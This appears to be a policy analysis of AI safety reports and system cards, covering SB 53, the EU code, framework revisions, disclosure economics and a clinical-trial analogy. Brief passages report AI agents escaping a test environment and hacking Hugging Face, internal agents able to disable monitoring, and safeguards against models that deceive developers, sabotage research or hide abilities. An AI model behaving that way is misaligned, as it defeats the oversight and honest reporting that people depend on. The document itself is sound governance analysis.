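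Wan and colleagues also found that companies usually published their tests of abilities and risks but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that big developers want to avoid a conspicuously low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. On many of the most neglected subjects, they do not expect market forces to improve disclosure, and they suggest that governments consider stepping in.

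## California's SB 53 and the European code: the practice enters law

In December 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggested that governments consider intervening. California had already done so with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before and asked a working group for recommendations. A State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 much narrower than that bill and a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

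Legislators built SB 53 on what companies were already doing. They found, in the text of the law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all reported consistently or sufficiently. SB 53 sets a deadline for reporting on a model and a penalty for failing to do so, neither of which was in the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024.

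### What California requires

The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Models below the computing threshold are exempt, however capable they are. Legislators acknowledged that these models might eventually need legislation too, and the state must review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

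A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to be covered, Google could hardly have justified its three-week delay under this rule, although it might have argued that the exception applied because it said the release was for collecting feedback. The definition also includes limited releases, so Anthropic probably had a legal duty to publish a report when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to outside organisations for security work in April 2026, though the report didn't have to be anywhere near 244 pages long.

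The required contents are short:

- **Every frontier developer** must give its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.
- **A large frontier developer** must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework.

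SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can comply without addressing bias, medical errors or self-harm.

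A developer can use a system card or model card as the report, provided it includes the required information. The law mentions both by name. It also encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but does not require them to.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large ones may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

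The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must publish a report but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

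Legislators largely left developers to settle the dispute over OpenAI's Pro models. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. The computing threshold counts only training, so it is unclear whether using more computation to run a model could ever count as a substantial modification.

### The European code, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. For the most capable models, signatories report their risk assessment and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but they publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Act also requires providers to publish a summary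 of the content used to train the model, and few system cards include a comparable one.

Signatories must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why it changed, as Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision*. A regulator may therefore know far more about a model than the people who use it. Similarly, large developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and the public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests.

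New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it shares its core template with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and most of it also takes effect in January 2027.

From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York, and lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also mentions requirements to publish audit results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as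 a move from transparency to verification. However, a compliance audit may not go as far as the outside audits that Mitchell and colleagues recommended in 2019, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without judging whether they were good tests.

### How the laws compare with existing practice

| Requirement | Where | Compared with what leading developers already did |
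|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, restrictions, languages, release date | California | Repeats it; much of this was in the 2019 model card |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk tests and results | California | Repeats it, but asks for less than the longest cards, which also describe methods |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | California | Repeats it; asks for less than cards that name the testers and report their findings |
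| Report no later than deployment | California | Goes further; Google, OpenAI and xAI had all published reports weeks late |
| Explanation of redactions | California | Goes further; OpenAI gave one joint reason for everything it withheld about GPT-4 |
| Compliance with the developer's own framework | California | Goes further; a breach previously cost only reputation |
| Risk report and framework updates for the regulator | EU code | Goes further, but mostly out of public view |
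| Public summary of training content | EU AI Act | Goes further than most system cards |
| Annual independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Goes further |
| Bias, everyday errors, model welfare | Not in California's report | Asks for less; recent long cards cover some or all of these |

California's most demanding clauses concern timing and honesty. The required content is so modest that a company could meet it in a few pages.

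### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework and therefore the law.

OpenAI did publish a system card. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the argument was about safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring these safeguards for any model at the High level in cybersecurity, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

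OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this explanation in the system card. OpenAI had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the views of internal experts, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

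Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

This last objection is hard to answer, because a framework does little to constrain a model's release if the developer can decide what the framework means in that model's card. The law's good-faith exception may not help OpenAI much either, because it covers statements, such as a claim to have followed the framework, but not the separate duty to comply with the framework. But OpenAI may be right about what its policy meant, and only a court could decide that.

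The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law lets companies choose and change their own safety plans, as long as they follow them and describe them honestly.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

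A system card may truthfully report that a model is below a danger threshold even though the developer has moved the threshold since its last card. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how easily readers could notice such changes. Zhu collected 43 framework versions from twelve developers, including files that a company had replaced without a new version number, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers.

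Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the consequence of crossing it, or the strength of the developer's obligation. Eight of the pairs came with a changelog or announcement from the company. For each material change in these pairs, Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The share of "silent" changes has a strict and a lenient version:

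*strict rate = (S + P) / M*

*lenient rate = S / M*

Of 392 material changes (*M*), the company's account omitted 118 (*S*) and mentioned 134 only in general terms (*P*). The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the omitted changes, is 30%.

Leaving aside new commitments, 75% of the 306 material changes across all twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where the company had published an account of its revisions, 70% of these changes were silent on the strict measure, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

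The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, while Claude models did the first round of coding and the repeat checks. No other person coded the changes independently, and Anthropic's own frameworks were part of the sample. The models often disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments also lowers the strict rate to 49%. But even on the lenient measure, readers would have missed almost a third of the changes. The study does not show that companies meant to hide them.

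SB 53 does not solve this problem. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it need not list what changed. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before the law took effect and 67% for those after it, although three pairs and five pairs are too few to measure an effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing all edits would be enough, and Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict measure.

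### A minimum or a checklist

Supporters of these laws can point to launches like that of Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI waited 42 days to publish its test results, which would have been illegal if SB 53 had applied. A legal duty to publish also still applies if competitors stop publishing.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether the law secures this minimum. SB 53 had been in force for six months when SpaceXAI published its Grok 4.5 card six days after the model's launch. If the model was above the computing threshold, the required information was due by launch. SpaceXAI could have published that information elsewhere on its website, so the late card does not prove a violation. But such delays were still possible in 2026, and the state does not appear to have taken public action over this one.

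Critics worry that developers will treat the legal minimum as enough. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. A company could respond to a demand for better tests by saying that it had complied with the law. OpenAI at first defended itself similarly over GPT-5.3-Codex, though it went on to explain its reasoning.

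Anthropic has gone further in separating legal compliance from its voluntary policy. Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has a Frontier Compliance Framework, parts of which follow the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its security-audit commitments into this second document without mentioning the connection in its account of the revision. Anthropic had also withdrawn three earlier versions, so readers could not check its published list of changes.

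The leading developers still publish more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic published its longest cards after the law took effect, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers many subjects that California does not require. The law seems likely to matter most for developers that would otherwise publish late or not at all. It gives the others little reason to write more, and they could shorten their cards a great deal without breaking it. A federal law could also override SB 53. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to the CBS News article *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

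### Safety statements as evidence

The largest legal case so far rests on other laws. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading and the company did not follow its internal policies.

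The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and take away profits from the alleged misconduct. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation, far below the $1 million maximum under SB 53. The state may have chosen these laws because the public reports under SB 53 concern deployed models, and these agents were still in testing. OpenAI said that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident.

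Bonta also used OpenAI's disclosures against it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited an OpenAI report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had taken a similar approach in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings to argue that the companies know their products are dangerous and cannot control them.

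A plaintiff can use an admission in a system card to show that a company knew of a danger, and a reassurance to show that it misled people. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer general warnings to either, which would make system cards less informative.

Anthropic's stock-market listing could add to this pressure. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a 335-page document in which the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also tells investors that it makes judgement calls about whether models are safe enough to release and cannot guarantee its safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In his review *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi still found that the company played down the danger to sound as much like a normal business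 as possible.

US securities law lets investors sue over materially false or misleading statements in such a filing. Once shares trade, they can also sue over other public statements that mislead the market, which could include a system card. The sums could be far larger than a fine under SB 53. CBS News reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion. A 1% fall from $1 trillion would cost shareholders $10 billion, ten thousand times the maximum fine for one violation. To recover such a loss, they would have to show that Anthropic had misled them, not merely that a model had proved dangerous, and the 93 pages of warnings would help the company's defence.

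The listing therefore makes false reassurances more expensive for Anthropic, but it may not make the company disclose more. Google and Meta were already public companies when they published their sparse model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 in spring 2025.

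## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the disputes in which critics complained that a safety report was late, incomplete or missing. The days count from the release.

| Release | Missing at launch | Developer's explanation | Who objected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI, February 2025) | System card | None reported | Journalists | Card after 23 days |
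| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Any safety report | Experimental release; report "forthcoming" | Journalists, policy experts, PauseAI, about 60 parliamentarians | Short card after 22 days; dangerous-capability results after 34 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) | System card | "Not a frontier model" | Safety researchers, including a former employee | No card; some scores on a web page after about 30 days |
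| o3-pro (OpenAI, June 2025) | Its own test results | Same underlying model as o3 | Miles Brundage, Zvi Mowshowitz | No card; a fuller explanation in the GPT-5 card after about 60 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Any safety report | None | Samuel Marks of Anthropic, journalists | Seven-page card after 42 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | Its own test results | None at launch; OpenAI had defended earlier Pro models | Two safety researchers | No card; separate Pro tests for the next model after 49 days |
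| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, July 2026) | Model card | None reported | One reviewer | Card after 6 days |
| DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | None; neither company answered a survey | Future of Life Institute | The institute had found no such tests by June 2026 |

Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 all eventually got cards, after their developers had either given no reason for the delay or said that the report would come later. OpenAI never published cards for GPT-4.1, o3-pro or GPT-5.4 Pro, and in each case it could argue that the release did not need one. OpenAI seems to have avoided publishing more successfully by arguing about scope than xAI did by staying silent. But seven releases are too few to prove this, and OpenAI may have made the argument where it had already decided not to publish.

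### What the excuses concede

Critics judged the missing reports against what rivals did, which was possible only because most rivals published. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* complained that Google had released no system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, "unlike Anthropic, OpenAI, and even Meta". The word "even" suggests that readers already expected the least from Meta. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, the American developers reported safety tests, while the Chinese and French ones did not. The first sign of a norm, that most peers comply, therefore appears only among the American companies.

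The second sign is that companies that do not comply offer excuses. A company that calls a release "experimental" or "not a frontier model" is disputing whether that release needs a report, while accepting that other releases do. Google turned its excuse into a policy. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised one detailed technical report per model family and regular separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, observed that Google's rivals did not wait for a model to leave the experimental stage before reporting on it. A company that rejected the whole expectation would not have needed such a policy, because it could have said that safety reports were useless or that its test results were private.

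xAI is the contrast. In July 2025 it neither defended the missing report nor promised one, and only an outside adviser said that tests existed. Its silence could have meant that it rejected the expectation, had never thought about it or was not ready. The card it published in August brought its behaviour closer to that of its competitors, but xAI never acknowledged that it had owed anyone a report.

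Developers who make excuses for not publishing a card appear to respect the norm, but their excuses can also weaken it. If critics accept that Pro models need no card, the expectation covers fewer products and may exclude the most capable ones on sale.

The third sign, criticism, was plentiful and continued even after a company published a document. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called Google's first card "meager" and "worrisome". The critics were mostly journalists, campaigners, politicians and safety researchers, with very few customers among them. One paying OpenAI user found the missing GPT-4.1 card a little concerning, but none of the coverage mentions a lost contract. If bad press is the only sanction, its force depends on how much a company minds it.

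### A norm with a tipping point

A simple model shows how criticism could sustain the practice. A developer publishes a safety report if

*s × p > c*

Here *c* is what a developer loses by publishing, including staff time and embarrassment, *p* is the share of its peers who publish, and *s* is the sanction it would suffer if it were the only one that did not publish. Multiplying *s* by *p* reflects that an omission stands out more when fewer others make it. Publishing is the better choice when *p* is above the tipping point, *c/s*.

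In an example with invented numbers, ten similar developers each face a cost of 4 for publishing and a maximum sanction of 9 for staying silent. The tipping point is 4/9 of peers publishing, or about 44%. If five of a developer's nine peers publish, the sanction for silence is 5, so it does better to publish. If only four do, the sanction is 4, which only equals the cost of publishing. When all ten publish, the practice can survive four permanent dropouts, but a fifth would lead the rest to stop.

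If journalists lose interest and the maximum sanction falls to 4.5, all ten developers still do better to publish, so a count of cards would still show full compliance. But the tipping point has risen to 89%. If one developer permanently stops publishing, each of the others has eight publishing peers out of nine and faces a sanction of exactly 4, so they all stop too.

If the maximum sanction for not publishing is smaller than the burden of publishing, a developer's tipping point is above 100%, and it won't publish even if all its peers do. This may describe Mistral, whose leaders play down the most serious risks.

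The model fits several of the cases:

- **Lapses that few people notice last longer.** Critics spotted the missing Grok 4 report at once and xAI published a card within six weeks, while the gap for Pro models persisted from o3-pro to GPT-5.4 Pro.
- **Developers look for cheaper ways to comply.** A six-page card costs less than a full report and ends the plainest complaint, that there is no card at all.
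- **Publication follows criticism.** Google's first card came a week after Fortune's article about its absence, and xAI's came 34 days after a similar article.

The last point is weak evidence, because nobody knows when the two companies would have published without the articles. The model also has trouble explaining GPT-4.1. OpenAI did not produce a card for it, even though critics noticed the omission within a day and several of OpenAI's peers were publishing theirs. The model can explain this if the scope argument reduced the sanction, but it is hard to refute a model when *s* can be adjusted after the fact. Nobody has measured *s* or *c* for any developer.

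The practice of publishing cards did not collapse after the lapses of 2025, though they might have been expected to spread. Five of the disputes in the table began between February and July of that year, but Google published its card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release that November. Either the share of developers publishing cards had stayed above the tipping point, or something other than peer pressure was sustaining the practice.

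Criticism for not publishing also cannot explain how the practice began. A developer faces no such criticism when none of its peers publish, so the first to write a long safety report must have had another reason. OpenAI was in roughly that position with GPT-4 in March 2023.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have an explanation for disclosure that doesn't depend on critics. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does and can withhold facts but not lie about them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer does best to assume that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. The salesman's best response is then to disclose everything. Dranove and Jin (2010) review this research in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. They credit Sanford Grossman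 with the same result, also in 1981, and call it "unraveling".

Suppose developers are spread evenly over a safety scale from 0 to 100, and buyers pay more for a model they believe is safer. These numbers are invented too.

1. At first nobody publishes, so buyers assume the average, 50, for every model. Developers above 50 are getting less than they deserve, and they publish.
2. The silent developers now lie between 0 and 50, and buyers assume an average of 25. Everyone above 25 publishes.
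3. Buyers lower their estimate to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

On this account, safety reports would spread without pledges, journalists or laws, but that depends on strong assumptions, several of which fail for AI.

**Publishing has a cost.** If it costs the equivalent of 10 points, a developer with a score of *t* gets *t* − 10 by publishing. When everyone below *t* stays silent, buyers value a silent developer at *t*/2. The two choices are equally good when

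*t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20*

Developers below 20 therefore don't publish. At a cost of 50, even the safest developer gains nothing by publishing. Dranove and Jin add that, in economic theory, compulsory disclosure is wasteful if cost is the only reason for not disclosing. This is an argument for keeping legally required reports short.

**Some developers may have nothing to disclose.** *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by Ronald Dye, who showed that sellers with bad news can hide among those who have no information. Suppose publishing is free, but half of the developers have run no tests and buyers cannot tell which half. The models without published results then include untested ones, which average 50, and tested ones that scored badly. Their combined average settles at about 41, so a developer whose model scored below that gains by keeping quiet.

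Once xAI's adviser had said that the company had run dangerous-capability tests on Grok 4, buyers could no longer assume that it had no results to publish. A sceptical buyer should therefore have trusted xAI less after the assurance than before. A rule that forces developers to publish their results can also give them a reason to run fewer tests. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its research on side effects because it would have to publish the findings.

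**Buyers cannot check the report.** Milgrom's salesman cannot lie, because he can demonstrate the product or because the law forbids false advertising, but outsiders cannot repeat many of the tests in a system card. If a developer whose true score is 10 can claim 60, buyers will discount everyone's claims, and an honest developer will gain less by publishing. There is also no fixed list of tests, so readers often cannot tell that a result is missing.

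Buyers may not notice or care whether a model has a system card. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants usually didn't display their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Most chatbot users have never looked for a system card and are unlikely to think less of a model without one. Some may even prefer a model that scores high on a dangerous-capability test, since the same skill can help a legitimate biologist or programmer. The argument assumes that everyone wants the higher score on a single scale.

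Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest evidence against unravelling. Google concluded that the model had not reached a dangerous level, yet it withheld this good news for 34 days, and customers did not visibly leave out of suspicion. OpenAI's Pro models fit the theory somewhat better. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately in biology, the model scored higher than the ordinary version, so the results missing for earlier Pro models may have been less reassuring than those in the cards. That is a guess, because OpenAI may never have tested those earlier models separately.

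Dranove and Jin also describe a case in which a whole industry has a reason to withhold information. Cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would reduce demand for every brand. Several AI developers, by contrast, publish warnings about their own industry. They may not expect the warnings to reduce demand, and some critics suspect they expect the warnings to increase it.

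### Publicity

If safety reports are advertising, developers can be expected to publish them at launch, when the public is paying attention, and to fill them with flattering results while leaving out embarrassing ones. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards come close to this, since most of their pages describe what the models can do. The companies that signed the White House commitments also reported capabilities more readily than limitations.

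The late cards are hard to explain as advertising. xAI published the Grok 4 card six weeks after the launch, and the card included a poor result on honesty. OpenAI likewise gained no obvious sales from disclosing that government testers had broken through GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. A company might accept some embarrassment to look honest, but that works only because readers think an honest developer should publish such things, so the company is partly profiting from a norm.

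Publicity is a more convincing explanation for the first long reports, and for the length of reports today. A developer can gain a reputation for care by publishing more than its rivals, even if nobody would punish it for publishing less.

### The prospect of a law

Companies might also publish because they expect lawmakers to require it, or because they hope to persuade lawmakers that a law is unnecessary. If so, they would probably publish more when a law looks likely and less when it doesn't.

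The timing in 2025 is fairly consistent with companies responding to political and legal pressure. Nolan and Kahn noted that Google's report was missing at a time when the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era order on AI and Vice President JD Vance was calling for "pro-growth AI policies". They suggested that this political change and growing rivalry between companies might be leading some to retreat from their commitments. European duties then took effect in August, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. xAI's card of 20 August mentioned customers in the EU, and Google was prompt in publishing its card for Gemini 3 Pro, which came seven weeks after SB 53 was signed.

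But the same dates fit other explanations. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first and to dominate, which would make it harder to wait for a report, whatever Washington did. Google's prompt publication of its card also followed a critical letter from parliamentarians in August.

Legal requirements don't explain the length of the longest cards, because California would accept a few pages. They also don't easily explain Mistral's case. The company is based in the European Union, which has some of the most detailed rules, yet the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests in Mistral's public documents. The European code may help explain this, since it mainly requires reports to a regulator, and a company can prepare for such a law without telling the public anything.

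There is better evidence that the law now influences how developers organise their documents. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes a Frontier Governance Framework in which OpenAI relates its practices to the California law and the European code and introduces "Safety and Security Model Reports". This does little to explain why OpenAI was publishing system cards before the law or the code existed.

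Criticism and the prospect of a law are also hard to separate. When Kevin Bankston criticized Google, for example, he also warned that lawmakers might have to step in. In the threshold model, a credible threat of legislation is part of *s*. If developers had hoped to avoid a law by publishing, they failed in California, where legislators based their requirements on the voluntary practice.

Criticism is the best of the four explanations for the excuses and for the cards that appeared after complaints. It cannot explain the first long reports, which publicity helps explain. Unravelling explains the cases least well, mainly because most users neither look for the reports nor draw conclusions from their absence.

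### What medical journals did in 2005

Clinical trial registration is an older disclosure practice. Researchers who register a trial publicly state what they are testing and how they will judge success. Without registration, a company can run several trials of a drug and publish only the favourable ones, leaving doctors unaware of the others.

The United States had required registration since 1997, but only for trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. The government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012), the government had no way to ensure that privately funded trials were included.

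In 2004, the editors of 11 leading medical journals made registration a condition for considering a paper on a clinical trial. Under *Clinical Trial Registration*, a statement by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, researchers who began recruiting patients after 1 July 2005 had to register first, and those with trials already under way had until 13 September. The editors expected sponsors to complain about bureaucracy and about revealing their plans to competitors, but argued that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks. AI developers now similarly cite competition as a reason for withholding information.

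Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries before and after the deadline.

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Industry trials of treatments | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials of treatments by universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Organisations registering studies | 667 | 1,969 |

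The number of registered trials rose by 73% in less than five months. There was no comparison group, but two details make it likely that the journals caused most of the increase. First, new registrations spiked in the weeks around 13 September. Second, companies registered many trials that the 1997 law did not require them to register. Of the industry trials added in this period, 45% fell outside the type of drug application that the law covered, compared with 4% of those in the registry in May.

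Evidence from Japan provides some further support. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a registry there, found a similar peak around September 2005 and attributed it mainly to the journals' announcement. Monthly registrations then fell and stayed below 40 for about two and a half years. Part of the surge evidently came from researchers registering trials they had already begun.

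The growth continued in the United States. In *Update on Trials Registration*, Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) reported more than 40,000 registered trials by April 2007 and wrote that registration had gone from the exception to the rule in three years. They edited the journals in question, so they were judging their own policy, but the registry's figures support them.

Later that year, Congress passed a stronger law that covered more trials and required summary results for some of them. *History, Policies, and Laws*, the registry's timeline, lists penalties including the loss of government research grants and fines of up to $10,000 a day. A daily fine suits late reports because it grows with the delay. At the maximum rate, xAI would have owed $420,000 for its 42-day delay.

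### Registered, but not always informative

Like model cards, the trial entries often left out important information. In May 2005, the drug company Merck used a vague term such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name in 91% of its entries. By October the share was below 1%, so pressure could improve what companies disclosed as well as how many trials they registered. But 24% of the industry trials registered between May and October had nothing in the field for the main outcome, the result by which the researchers would judge the treatment. Novartis filled it in for 8 of its 239 new trials. When Zarin and colleagues examined 657 completed entries from the ten largest companies, only 31% gave both a specific measure and when the researchers would take it.

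Compliance also depended on who was checking. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined randomised trials published in November 2010. Reports gave a registration number in 38 of 39 cases (97%) in the committee's own journals, 95 of 190 (50%) in other journals that followed its guidelines, and 33 of 73 (45%) in journals that did not. Some researchers had registered without printing the number, and the committee's journals probably attract better-organised trials. Even so, the gap suggests that endorsing a rule does little unless an editor enforces it.

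Even prestigious journals did not fully enforce trial registration. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites one study that found no registration for 28% of trials in ten of the highest-impact journals, and another that found none for 39% of a broader sample of published trials.

### The missing gatekeeper

The journals succeeded where an unenforced law had failed because they controlled publication, which researchers wanted. An editor could refuse a paper for lack of a registration number whether or not other researchers had registered. In the threshold model, the condition for complying therefore no longer depends on the share of peers who comply and becomes *s > c*. There is no tipping point, and one researcher's lapse does not make it easier for the next to lapse. An enforced law works the same way.

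AI has no equivalent of the medical journal. Google and OpenAI release both their models and their safety reports on their own websites. Critics can complain about a missing card, but they cannot delay the launch. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late partly because nothing Google wanted depended on publishing it on time.

Some companies could do part of what the 11 journals did. Microsoft sells other developers' models through its catalogue and already refers buyers of Grok 4 to xAI's card. It could refuse to list models that have no card. Hugging Face could do the same for open-weight models, and large customers could require a safety report in their contracts. But a company that runs a catalogue earns money from the models it lists, and a developer that one cloud company turned away could go to another. The journals largely avoided this problem by announcing the same rule at the same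 time. Cloud companies would find that harder, since some of them develop competing models. The most capable developers could also keep selling directly to the public.

A gatekeeper would still have to decide what to accept. It could check in a minute that a card exists, but it would need an expert to judge whether a biology test was any good. Where a rule required an entry but left its contents to the sponsor, some entries listed no main outcome.

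Researchers must also register a trial before they recruit the first patient, a requirement that system cards lack. Anyone can later compare the published results with the outcomes the researchers said they would measure, and see which trials never produced a paper. AI developers name the risks they will test for in their safety frameworks, but they do not usually publish the tests planned for a particular model. If they did so before testing began, readers could notice a missing result, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer must be able to do.
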